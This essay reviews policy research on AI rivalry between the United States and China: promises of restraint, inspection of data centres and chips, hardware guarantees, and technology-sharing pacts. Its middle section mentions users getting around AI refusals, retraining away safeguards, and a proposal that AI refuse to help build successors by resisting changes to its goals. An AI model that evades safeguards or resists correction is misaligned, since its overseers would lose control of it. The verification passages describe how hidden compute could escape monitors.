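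The size of the penalty needed depends on how tempting dominance is. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) values winning an AI arms race outright at 100 and an outcome in which both sides settle for secure defences at 95, because he expects AI to make everyone so rich that conquest would add little. The temptation is therefore only 5, and a penalty of 5 would remove it. He concedes that these figures count only material welfare and may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. Governments have fought over such things often enough that a rival would be unwise to assume the temptation is so small.

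Breaking a public promise usually damages the promiser's reputation, a penalty known as audience costs, but this penalty looks too small to hold a dominant country to a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a state by cooperating less with it later, but a dominant country would have little need of their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling it as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

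With reducible costs, A hands over a tangible asset now and gets it back only if it leaves B alone. The deposit still has to be worth at least 100 in the example, but B no longer has to count on voters or foreign governments to impose the loss. In Patell and Guest's version, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway, which raises A's loss from a war from 10 to 110.

Some evidence suggests that people find this kind of signal convincing. In 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to rate, on a scale from 0 to 6, the credibility of a fictional country's threat to go to war with another over territory. When the threat involved a reducible cost, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at a low cost and 4.95 at a high one. With the other three kinds of cost, a low cost was no more convincing than none.

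These participants were judging threats, so the results are only a hint about how Chinese officials would judge an American promise not to attack. They also rated a threat with a high sunk cost as more credible than one with no sunk cost (4.27 versus 3.42), although sunk costs should make no difference in Patell and Guest's game. A rival that reasoned like Quek's participants might be reassured by a gesture that an aggressive state would also be willing to make.

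### When modest reassurance is enough

Rivals are unlikely to be certain of American dominance, and doubt makes the task much easier. If no penalty binds A, B compares the cost of war, 10, with its expected loss from waiting. Let p be the chance that A will exploit it. B waits as long as

50p ≤ 10, or p ≤ 20%.

The risk that A exploits B is the chance that A achieves dominance multiplied by the chance that it would then want to exploit B. If B thinks A is 50 per cent likely to be aggressive, but sees only a 30 per cent chance that A could achieve dominance, the risk is 15 per cent. That is low enough for B to wait, even though A may well be aggressive.

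If the chance of A becoming dominant rose to 60 per cent, the danger would be 30 per cent and B would attack. A could prevent this by persuading B that the chance of aggression was no more than a third. If B were certain that A would become dominant, A would have to lower that estimate to 20 per cent. Reassurance that is sufficient today may therefore fail as AI improves, even if American intentions have not changed.

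Informed people disagree widely about the chance of dominance. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had spent some time investigating the question commented on the essay, putting the chance below 10 per cent. If B expected A to develop superintelligence alone and thought A was 50 per cent likely to be aggressive, B would attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate but wait if it accepted the reader's.

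The 20 per cent threshold also depends on how much B would lose by attacking. Quiet sabotage, with a loss of only 2, would lower it to 4 per cent, so modest reassurance may prevent a war without preventing sabotage. The threshold also falls if B would lose more by being exploited. If that loss were 500, a war in which B lost 10 would be worth fighting whenever the chance of exploitation was above 2 per cent, although B would presumably lose far more than 10 on that scale in a nuclear war.

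Even if B is sure that A's present government is restrained, it may fear that A will have turned aggressive by the time it is dominant. The same threshold applies here, so without a binding penalty B waits only if it puts the chance of this at 20 per cent or less. Patell and Guest conclude that changing intentions can undermine a promise that would otherwise work. This seems too pessimistic if the penalty is large, because a penalty of 100 would also restrain a newly aggressive government, unless that government valued dominance at more than 100.

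When rivals are this uncertain, even measures that give up almost no security or freedom of action can help. Private assurances are weak evidence because anyone can give them, but years of consistent statements may shift a rival's estimate a little. Regular meetings can renew the assurances as governments change, and they give Washington a chance to learn whether a rival is considering an attack. The president could also appoint commanders and officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

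Careless statements can undermine promises of restraint. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", which a planner in Beijing could reasonably take as evidence of aggression.

The promise may only have to last until China catches up. If China expected to do so within five years, it would need to feel safe only for that long.

### Rules for AI systems and limits on presidents

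Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already pledged in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China to respect other countries' sovereignty. An AI that followed this rule would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Private companies write model specifications, so the US government would need their cooperation. It would also have to keep the rule in the versions of the AI it buys for military use. It could set up a public process for changing the rule, audit any version without the rule, and let very few people use such versions.

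A government would give up little by adopting the rule as a statement of intent. The rule might stop an AI from helping with some ordinary intelligence operations abroad, but it would tie the government's hands only weakly, since removing it would bring only some delay and embarrassment.

A much stronger version would be a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes trampling impossible or nearly so. Every powerful American AI would either lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to achieve this. Users often find ways around an AI's refusals, and anyone who holds the model weights can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. Computer chips that enforce limits on AI might help, but they could take several years to develop. Rivals would also need proof that the United States was not hiding an unconstrained AI.

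Even a perfect guarantee about an AI's behaviour might not cover its inventions. A model that refused to plan an attack could still do the research behind a new weapon. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also keep the country from doing much useful science.

The model might also help build a successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest consider having each generation of AI refuse to work on such a successor, but they see serious dangers in this. The AI would have to resist changes to its goals, and developers may need to make such changes to prevent accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in a bad principle. The United States would give up some control over its own AI to reassure other countries.

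Congress could instead limit the president's freedom to start a war. The Constitution requires its approval for a formal war, but presidents have often used force without it. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration also said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Patell and Guest propose that Congress insist on consultation before any use of force against a foreign state, so that a president who exploited a decisive advantage would have to defy Congress openly.

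Such a law would need careful wording to cover AI-guided weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A disarming strike with AI-guided weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in a day and involve no soldiers. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep it limited beyond 180 days. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions and ending an exemption that lets the Pentagon tell only a few members of Congress about some of its most secret weapons programmes.

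The consultation these limits require would slow the United States down and make leaks more likely. That could be dangerous if the president had a good reason to strike first, such as stopping an imminent attack. New rules for AI-derived weapons might also alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near. A more basic weakness is that Congress can repeal any law it passes, so a rival worried about future American governments would be only partly reassured.

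### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept their remaining proposals today, since they lie far outside normal security policy. One is escrow, in which a third party would hold American assets and keep them if the United States broke its promise. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could attack the next day. AI chips could instead stay on deposit indefinitely, because the United States could keep using them remotely for ordinary work. It would keep many of its chips in a country where it had little control, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

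The number of chips that would be enough is hard to determine, because a deposit small enough for Congress to accept might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also try to take its chips back by force, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

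The arrangement would create a lasting vulnerability for the United States. The host might cut off the chips during an unrelated dispute, and foreign agents might find them easier to reach than chips in America. Like MAIM, the arrangement would leave valuable equipment within reach of others. But the host would punish an American attack after it happened, whereas a rival using MAIM would sabotage American AI development before any attack.

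Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an enemy's aggression. Drexler described the idea in the 1980s and now argues that advanced AI could make it possible to build tightly constrained weapons in huge numbers. The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, though they restrain individuals and not the military as a whole.

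A system that unlocks a weapon only when it detects a war can make errors. The weapon's owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep it locked. When negotiating the unlocking conditions, each government would favour those it secretly knew how to fake.

A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But the same limit would prevent the missile from being used in retaliation, so it would no longer work as a deterrent.

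Interceptors would fit the idea better, since they fire only at incoming missiles. But like any missile shield, even interceptors that always obeyed this rule could help their owner strike first with other weapons. Active shields would therefore reassure a rival only if they made up a large share of the arsenal, as Patell and Guest recognise, and if the unconstrained weapons were too weak for a disarming strike. The United States would have to give up most of its ability to strike first, including to forestall an imminent attack, and its defences might be locked when it needed them.

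Under automatic degradation, a detector would automatically trigger a punishment if it picked up credible evidence of an American first strike. The punishment might be to cut power to important military data centres, or to lock weapons or financial systems for a set period. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An override like this vote could prevent a disaster after a false alarm, but a dominant state might use it to escape the punishment.

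False alarms could make the penalty as harmful as the war it was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be at least 100, and war caused a loss of 10. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that the detector triggered by mistake, or because an enemy had forged the evidence, the expected loss over ten years would be about 10. A smaller penalty would reduce the harm from false alarms, but it might not restrain an aggressive government.

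Leaders may reject such devices whatever the odds. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that, contrary to Schelling's account of the Cold War, states generally avoid tying their hands because leaders want to stay free to avoid the wrong war. His argument concerns promises to fight, and leaders may accept a promise not to attack more readily because it can't drag their country into a war. But a device that could shut down their own forces during a crisis would take away much of the freedom they value.

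### Whether restraint invites coercion

Many Americans would object to making any concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. War with a near-equal would be extremely destructive even if America had a good chance of winning, so the strategy makes sense as long as being able to trample others isn't worth that risk. In the game, a restrained state gives up nothing it wants and avoids a loss of 10.

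Patell and Guest's reply addresses the complaint that restraint is too generous, but a promise of restraint might also encourage further demands. Once the United States had shown that it could bind itself, China might threaten to attack unless the United States made other commitments, such as ending its support for Taiwan. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the ability to make binding promises could help adversaries coerce America. They leave the problem to future research, which they suggest could develop mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but not unreasonable ones.

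In the game, a penalty of 100 removes B's fear of exploitation. B would then lose 10 by attacking and protect itself from nothing, so a threat to attack unless A concedes more is hard to believe. Weaker reassurance gives A less protection against such threats. A rival that puts the danger at 19 per cent can plausibly claim that one more piece of bad news would push it into war, and it has reason to exaggerate its fear because nobody else can see its estimate. The measures Washington could most easily accept offer weaker reassurance, so they would leave it most open to further demands.

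## Opening AI projects to inspection without exposing them

Rivals are more likely to believe a country's promise of restraint if they can see what it is building. But what their inspectors see may also help them copy the work or attack it. An inspector checking a data centre for the training of a forbidden model will also learn which chips the centre uses, how they are connected, and where the power and cooling enter the building. The owner can protect these secrets by refusing the visit, but rivals then have to guess what is inside, and may assume the worst if they are frightened.

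Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If foreign spies can penetrate it, rivals may steal enough research to keep pace, but if they can't, rivals may decide that only force will stop it. Very strict security would probably also mean gathering the work in a few places, where a single attack could destroy more of it. Joint safety research can also reveal sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of estimating the risk that AI-driven cyberattacks pose to a country's digital infrastructure, which might require telling a rival in detail how that infrastructure works.

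### Why inspections are hard to agree on

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. States often refuse such access because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. A workable agreement has to be transparent enough to catch cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

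Their model shows how good the inspections need to be. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds before the next check, and τ the chance that the check catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of cheating, and S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold only if

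(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that G is 300, S is 20 and k is 1. Inspectors then need to catch at least 23 per cent of secret efforts if each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding between checks, and at least 68 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent. If any inspections good enough to catch more than half would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive, the two states could agree to limit the slower technology but not the faster one. AI that speeds up its own development would therefore make agreements harder to reach, even if inspectors were as skilled as before.

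In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, but real inspections reveal more. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by using intelligence from inspection teams that the CIA had penetrated. Inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived and to the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

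Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it did not want France to discover how little it could do to keep its promise of protection. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count from outside the shipyards.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants. They settled for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought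 the risk acceptable.

### Would superintelligence be easier to inspect?

Katzke and Futerman think the trade-off between inspection and secrecy would be fairly mild for a ban on superintelligence projects, because they expect such projects to stand out from civilian AI. Satellites could spot the data centres without anyone going inside, and inspectors would learn little about the economy or the armed forces, especially if governments kept the largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect governments to accept the loss of some secrets, because a race would be so dangerous.

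Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are much more pessimistic about AI in general. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where states have reached almost no agreements. They expect military AI to fall there too. They suggest limiting how states behave instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

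The two views are compatible, but the exception for superintelligence depends on keeping such a project separate from other work. If a company trains its most advanced model on the same chips that serve its customers and government agencies, an inspector looking for the training run will see the other work too. Governments could require separate sites, but companies could then no longer switch chips between training and service as demand changed.

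### What outsiders can miss

MAIM depends on governments noticing dangerous AI projects in time to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm or a way of learning from less data may leave no trace outside the laboratory. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that required much less infrastructure than leading American ones.

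Arnold worries that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and needlessly sabotage the project, or miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. A government could also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. Spying makes matters worse, because a state that catches a foreign agent in its laboratory can't easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the research or steal it.

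Delayed information can do harm even when accurate. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms competing to advance a dangerous technology. If they see one another's progress only after a delay, they may race forever, or fight a short war of attrition that takes the technology past the point where they would stop if they were fully transparent.

Supporters of MAIM reply that a government can demand inspections under threat of sabotage. Iraq's experience suggests that this could easily fail. The threat makes openness more dangerous, because the inspected state knows that the inspectors' government is considering an attack. MAIM also requires that state to remain easy to sabotage, much the same exposure that Saddam refused to accept.

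An agreement also has to rule out secret data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think verification, or checking that another party is keeping to an agreement, is most likely to fail here. They measure a site's computing power in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

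A site near the limit of satellite detection could still train a large model. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the most that one draft agreement would allow for training a model. Another draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to detect. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public researchers can, but better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

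### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

The missile sensor of 1987 let inspectors check one fact without revealing other secrets, and researchers are looking for ways to do the same with AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country produced its declared models as it claims, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The available methods differ in what they can show and how much other information they reveal.

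| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspecting declared sites** | What hardware is there and whether it is switched on | Layout, equipment and weak points | Usable now |
| **Counting and tracking chips** | How many chips a country has and where they are | The size of its stockpile and the location of its sites | Partly usable now |
| **Fingerprinting network traffic** | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Little at first, more when someone checks the match | Design stage |
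| **Measuring power use** | Whether chips behave as the declared work would suggest | When and how hard a site is working | Unproven against deliberate disguise |
| **FlexHEGs** | Whether a chip kept to a particular rule | Very little, unless the device has a hidden flaw | Years away |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Whether staff know of violations | Anything else the staff reveal | Usable now, with uncertain results |

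#### Counting chips

Counting works best for new chips, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a way to check that it stays there. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, by one estimate.

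Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. Even a complete count would not show how the chips were being used, and it would give a rival a list of targets.

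#### Checking the work

Inspectors could check how a country uses its chips by recording the data that goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that turns all the site's traffic into short digital fingerprints and timestamps each one. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the data behind it, but any change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. The owner may later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. The design doesn't address whether the declared work is allowed or whether the country has other data centres.

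Power measurements need no access to the data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on recordings of the electric current feeding chips, including some made while the chips carried out training hidden within declared service to users, the kind of deception inspectors would have to detect. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it, but that researchers have not systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

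Even software that is 95 per cent accurate might not be good enough. If one job in 1,000 broke the rules and the software misjudged 5 per cent of both permitted and forbidden jobs, inspectors would face more than 50 false alarms for each violation they caught. Investigating them all would mean scrutinising a lot of legitimate work.

#### Guarantees built into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would seal a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip to monitor the instructions and data passing in and out. It could certify, without disclosing the model, that a training run stayed below a computing limit or that a developer had run a required safety test. Some versions could also block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys or disable the chip.

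Both countries would have to trust the device, and each might suspect the other of building in a backdoor for control or spying. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest designing it jointly, with each country's engineers justifying every choice to the other's. If the countries couldn't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

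Inspectors would also need to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if a country tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it tampered with one. A secret training run needs many compromised chips, whereas a thief might need only one to extract a powerful model. Random testing is therefore much better at exposing a large violation than at protecting the inspected country's secrets.

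FlexHEGs will not be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in limits would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. More generally, Ansari finds that the hardware methods most needed for international treaties are the least mature.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more hopeful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to very soon, given enough political will and the participation of the monitored countries. Baker and colleagues agree that interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

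An early agreement would therefore rely heavily on inspectors visiting buildings and questioning staff, which tends to expose unrelated secrets. A complete halt would be easier to check than a partial limit, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about the models it used to run. But the owner would lose much more from a halt than from a limit, so governments may find a halt harder to accept.

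### When inspection reveals a lead

A country ahead in AI may have more to fear from inspections revealing its strength than from their revealing weakness, which was Britain's concern. Coe and Vaynman cite earlier work showing that a state may hide its strength even if this leads to war, because an opponent that knew about it could prepare countermeasures. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival in a race for superintelligence may hold off from attacking because it thinks it can still win. An inspection that showed it was losing would remove that reason to wait.

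Suppose China thinks there is a one in four chance that the United States has a large lead. It puts the risk of American domination at 40 per cent if the lead is large and 4 per cent if it is small, and it will attack if the risk exceeds 20 per cent. Without inspections, the average risk is 13 per cent, so China waits. With inspections, it learns the size of the lead and attacks if the lead is large. Inspections therefore raise the chance of an attack from zero to one in four, by China's initial estimate.

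If China had instead started out believing there was a 50 per cent chance of a large lead, the average risk would have been 22 per cent, and without inspections it would have attacked. Inspections would halve the chance of an attack by reassuring China whenever the lead was small. Transparency therefore helps most when a rival already fears it is far behind, and is most dangerous when a rival wrongly believes the race is close.

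The leading country can't always avoid this problem by refusing inspections, because if countries with small leads usually accept them, a refusal suggests a large lead. It would be safer to agree on inspections early, before either government knows which country will be ahead, and to check compliance with a limit instead of measuring progress. A FlexHEG that certified only that a training run had stayed below a computing limit would not reveal how good the developer's algorithms were. But the rival would then get no warning if better algorithms had made a permitted training run dangerous.

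## Sharing technology with a rival or withholding it

A state that is behind in AI has little reason to accept limits on its research, even if inspectors can check them well, unless it gets something for staying behind. The leader could offer technology in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, works out when such a pact would hold with nobody to enforce it. In the pact, the laggard stops pursuing one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

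### A pact that holds because the race can resume

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of basic AI knowledge. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a probability ν of producing a discovery and a probability ϕ of causing a failure, such as an accident, that lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Each discovery that is new to both states has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.

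Each piece of knowledge is worth α per period. A state that has it alone gets all of α, and two states that both have it get α/2 each. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains τ in every later period and the other loses κ.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to acting as they would without it, which usually means racing. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without having to discover it, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state experiments and the other copies designs that already work.

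If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race instead of sharing technology, the leader goes on making discoveries and the gap widens. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race effectively, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard anticipates this and returns to the race before it is too late, so a leader that expects this has no reason to start paying. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always resume racing if the leader cheats. This partly solves Powell's commitment problem, because power does not shift between the two states until transformative AI arrives. In the model, sharing technology works and paying does not when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off.

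In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of making a discovery each period, and one new discovery in ten is transformative. Each piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research causes an expected 0.25 of harm per period to both sides, and payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value for each period of delay.

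With these numbers, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The table also shows the laggard's chance of winning if both states raced to the end, calculated from the same figures. The laggard has to draw level before it can win, and each extra discovery it has to make up cuts its chance by about 30 per cent.

| Leader's lead | Laggard's chance in an open race | Laggard prefers the pact? | Leader prefers the pact? |
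|---|---|---|---|
| **1 discovery** | 35% | No | Yes |
| **2 discoveries** | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| **3 discoveries** | 17% | Yes | No |

At a gap of one, the laggard has a better than one in three chance of winning and won't give it up. At a gap of three, its chance is about one in six, and the leader no longer finds it worthwhile to share discoveries to remove the threat. Each discovery the leader shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every period from then on, because it loses half the benefit of knowing something the laggard doesn't.

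High stakes make this pact possible, because a leader will keep sharing its discoveries only if it has a lot to lose. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would not keep sharing at any gap.

The pattern also depends on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race even without a pact. If they are worth a lot, both states race regardless of the gap between them. The narrow window in the table appears when the value is between these extremes.

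Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret but may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far off or if failures are frequent or costly, since a failure would also expose the secret work. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This version can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may run out of things to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating.

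It is hard to place the United States and China in the table because nobody knows how to count the discoveries between them. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead share all its research up to a certain date. A more serious problem is that the laggard in the model accepts certain defeat, partly because it has no way to attack or sabotage the leader. Once the leader reaches transformative AI, the laggard loses 4 in every period from then on. A state that expected the winner to dominate it might prefer an attack to the pact. Sharing would then have to come with a believable promise of restraint, or with an agreement that neither side takes the last step to transformative AI.

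### What Atoms for Peace spread

The model also assumes that the leader can share useful knowledge without sharing dangerous knowledge. In practice, software that guides a robot around a warehouse might also help guide a drone to a target.

In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world while trying to limit its dangers. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, credits the speech with laying the foundation for today's nuclear institutions. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, correctly objected in 1954 that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

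The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts only barred other countries from getting the weapons. Many of those countries, including some that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Washington and Moscow then added articles that protected civilian nuclear programmes and promised "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think the treaty fits their model. In their account, the superpowers were willing to share because several countries were close to building a bomb and most of the others were far enough from one to prefer help with nuclear power.

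Some historians doubt that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager cite one who argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some countries that never signed. They reply that the promise of help was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever the United States intended.

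Sharing civilian nuclear technology has had mixed results. Several studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. This may be partly because countries that already wanted a bomb had more reason to ask for reactors. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements first, which persuaded some countries to sign. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so, though alliances and security guarantees also helped to keep the number down.

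Sharing also creates more places from which technology can leak to third parties. Suppose each government that holds a powerful model has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing it to thieves. With one holder, the chance of a theft within five years is about 10 per cent. With five holders whose risks are independent, it is about 40 per cent. Unlike a reactor, which is hard to copy, stolen model weights can be copied as many times as the thief likes.

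The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence for sharing technology with a rival than for sharing it with other countries. The two superpowers were restraining other countries, and neither gave up its own arsenal in exchange for the other's reactor technology. Hatz reports an argument that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, Washington and Beijing would need a similar shared idea of stability before they could make such a bargain over AI.

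### Why Gorbachev did not believe Reagan

Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences is a closer precedent, because he made it to his country's main adversary. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders feared the shield would allow the United States to strike first. Reagan said he would share it so that both countries could be safe.

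Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milking machines, so Gorbachev doubted that it would hand over its most advanced military technology.

The offer was also weak because the United States would have to honor it only after building the shield. By then Reagan would have left office, and his successor would have much less to fear from breaking the promise. The successor would also have a good reason to break it, since anyone who studied the shield's design could look for ways through it. Reagan seems to have sincerely believed in sharing, but his sincerity could not settle doubts about what a successor would do.

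American officials would meet the same disbelief if they promised today to share the benefits of superintelligence with China later. A government that restricts chip sales has trouble persuading anyone that it will give away something far more valuable. Small transfers that begin now would be more convincing than the promise of a large one after the race, and Stafford and Trager's pact works this way.

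### Chips for Peace and four things to share

O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits of AI with member countries to compensate them for the burden of regulating it, and withholding chips and cloud computing from countries that refuse to join so that they can't undercut the members. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of advanced hardware.

The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Most of the help would go to poorer countries that would otherwise gain little from AI. They could choose from cheap access to models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own engineers, or cash. O'Keefe thinks the offers would have to be generous, because some poorer countries feel that nuclear aid fell short of its promises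 and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that American and Soviet companies competed in a similar way to sell nuclear power to developing countries. Such competition makes it harder for suppliers to insist on strict terms, because they fear losing the customer to a rival.

O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a country receive chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. How much this matters depends on what the country received.

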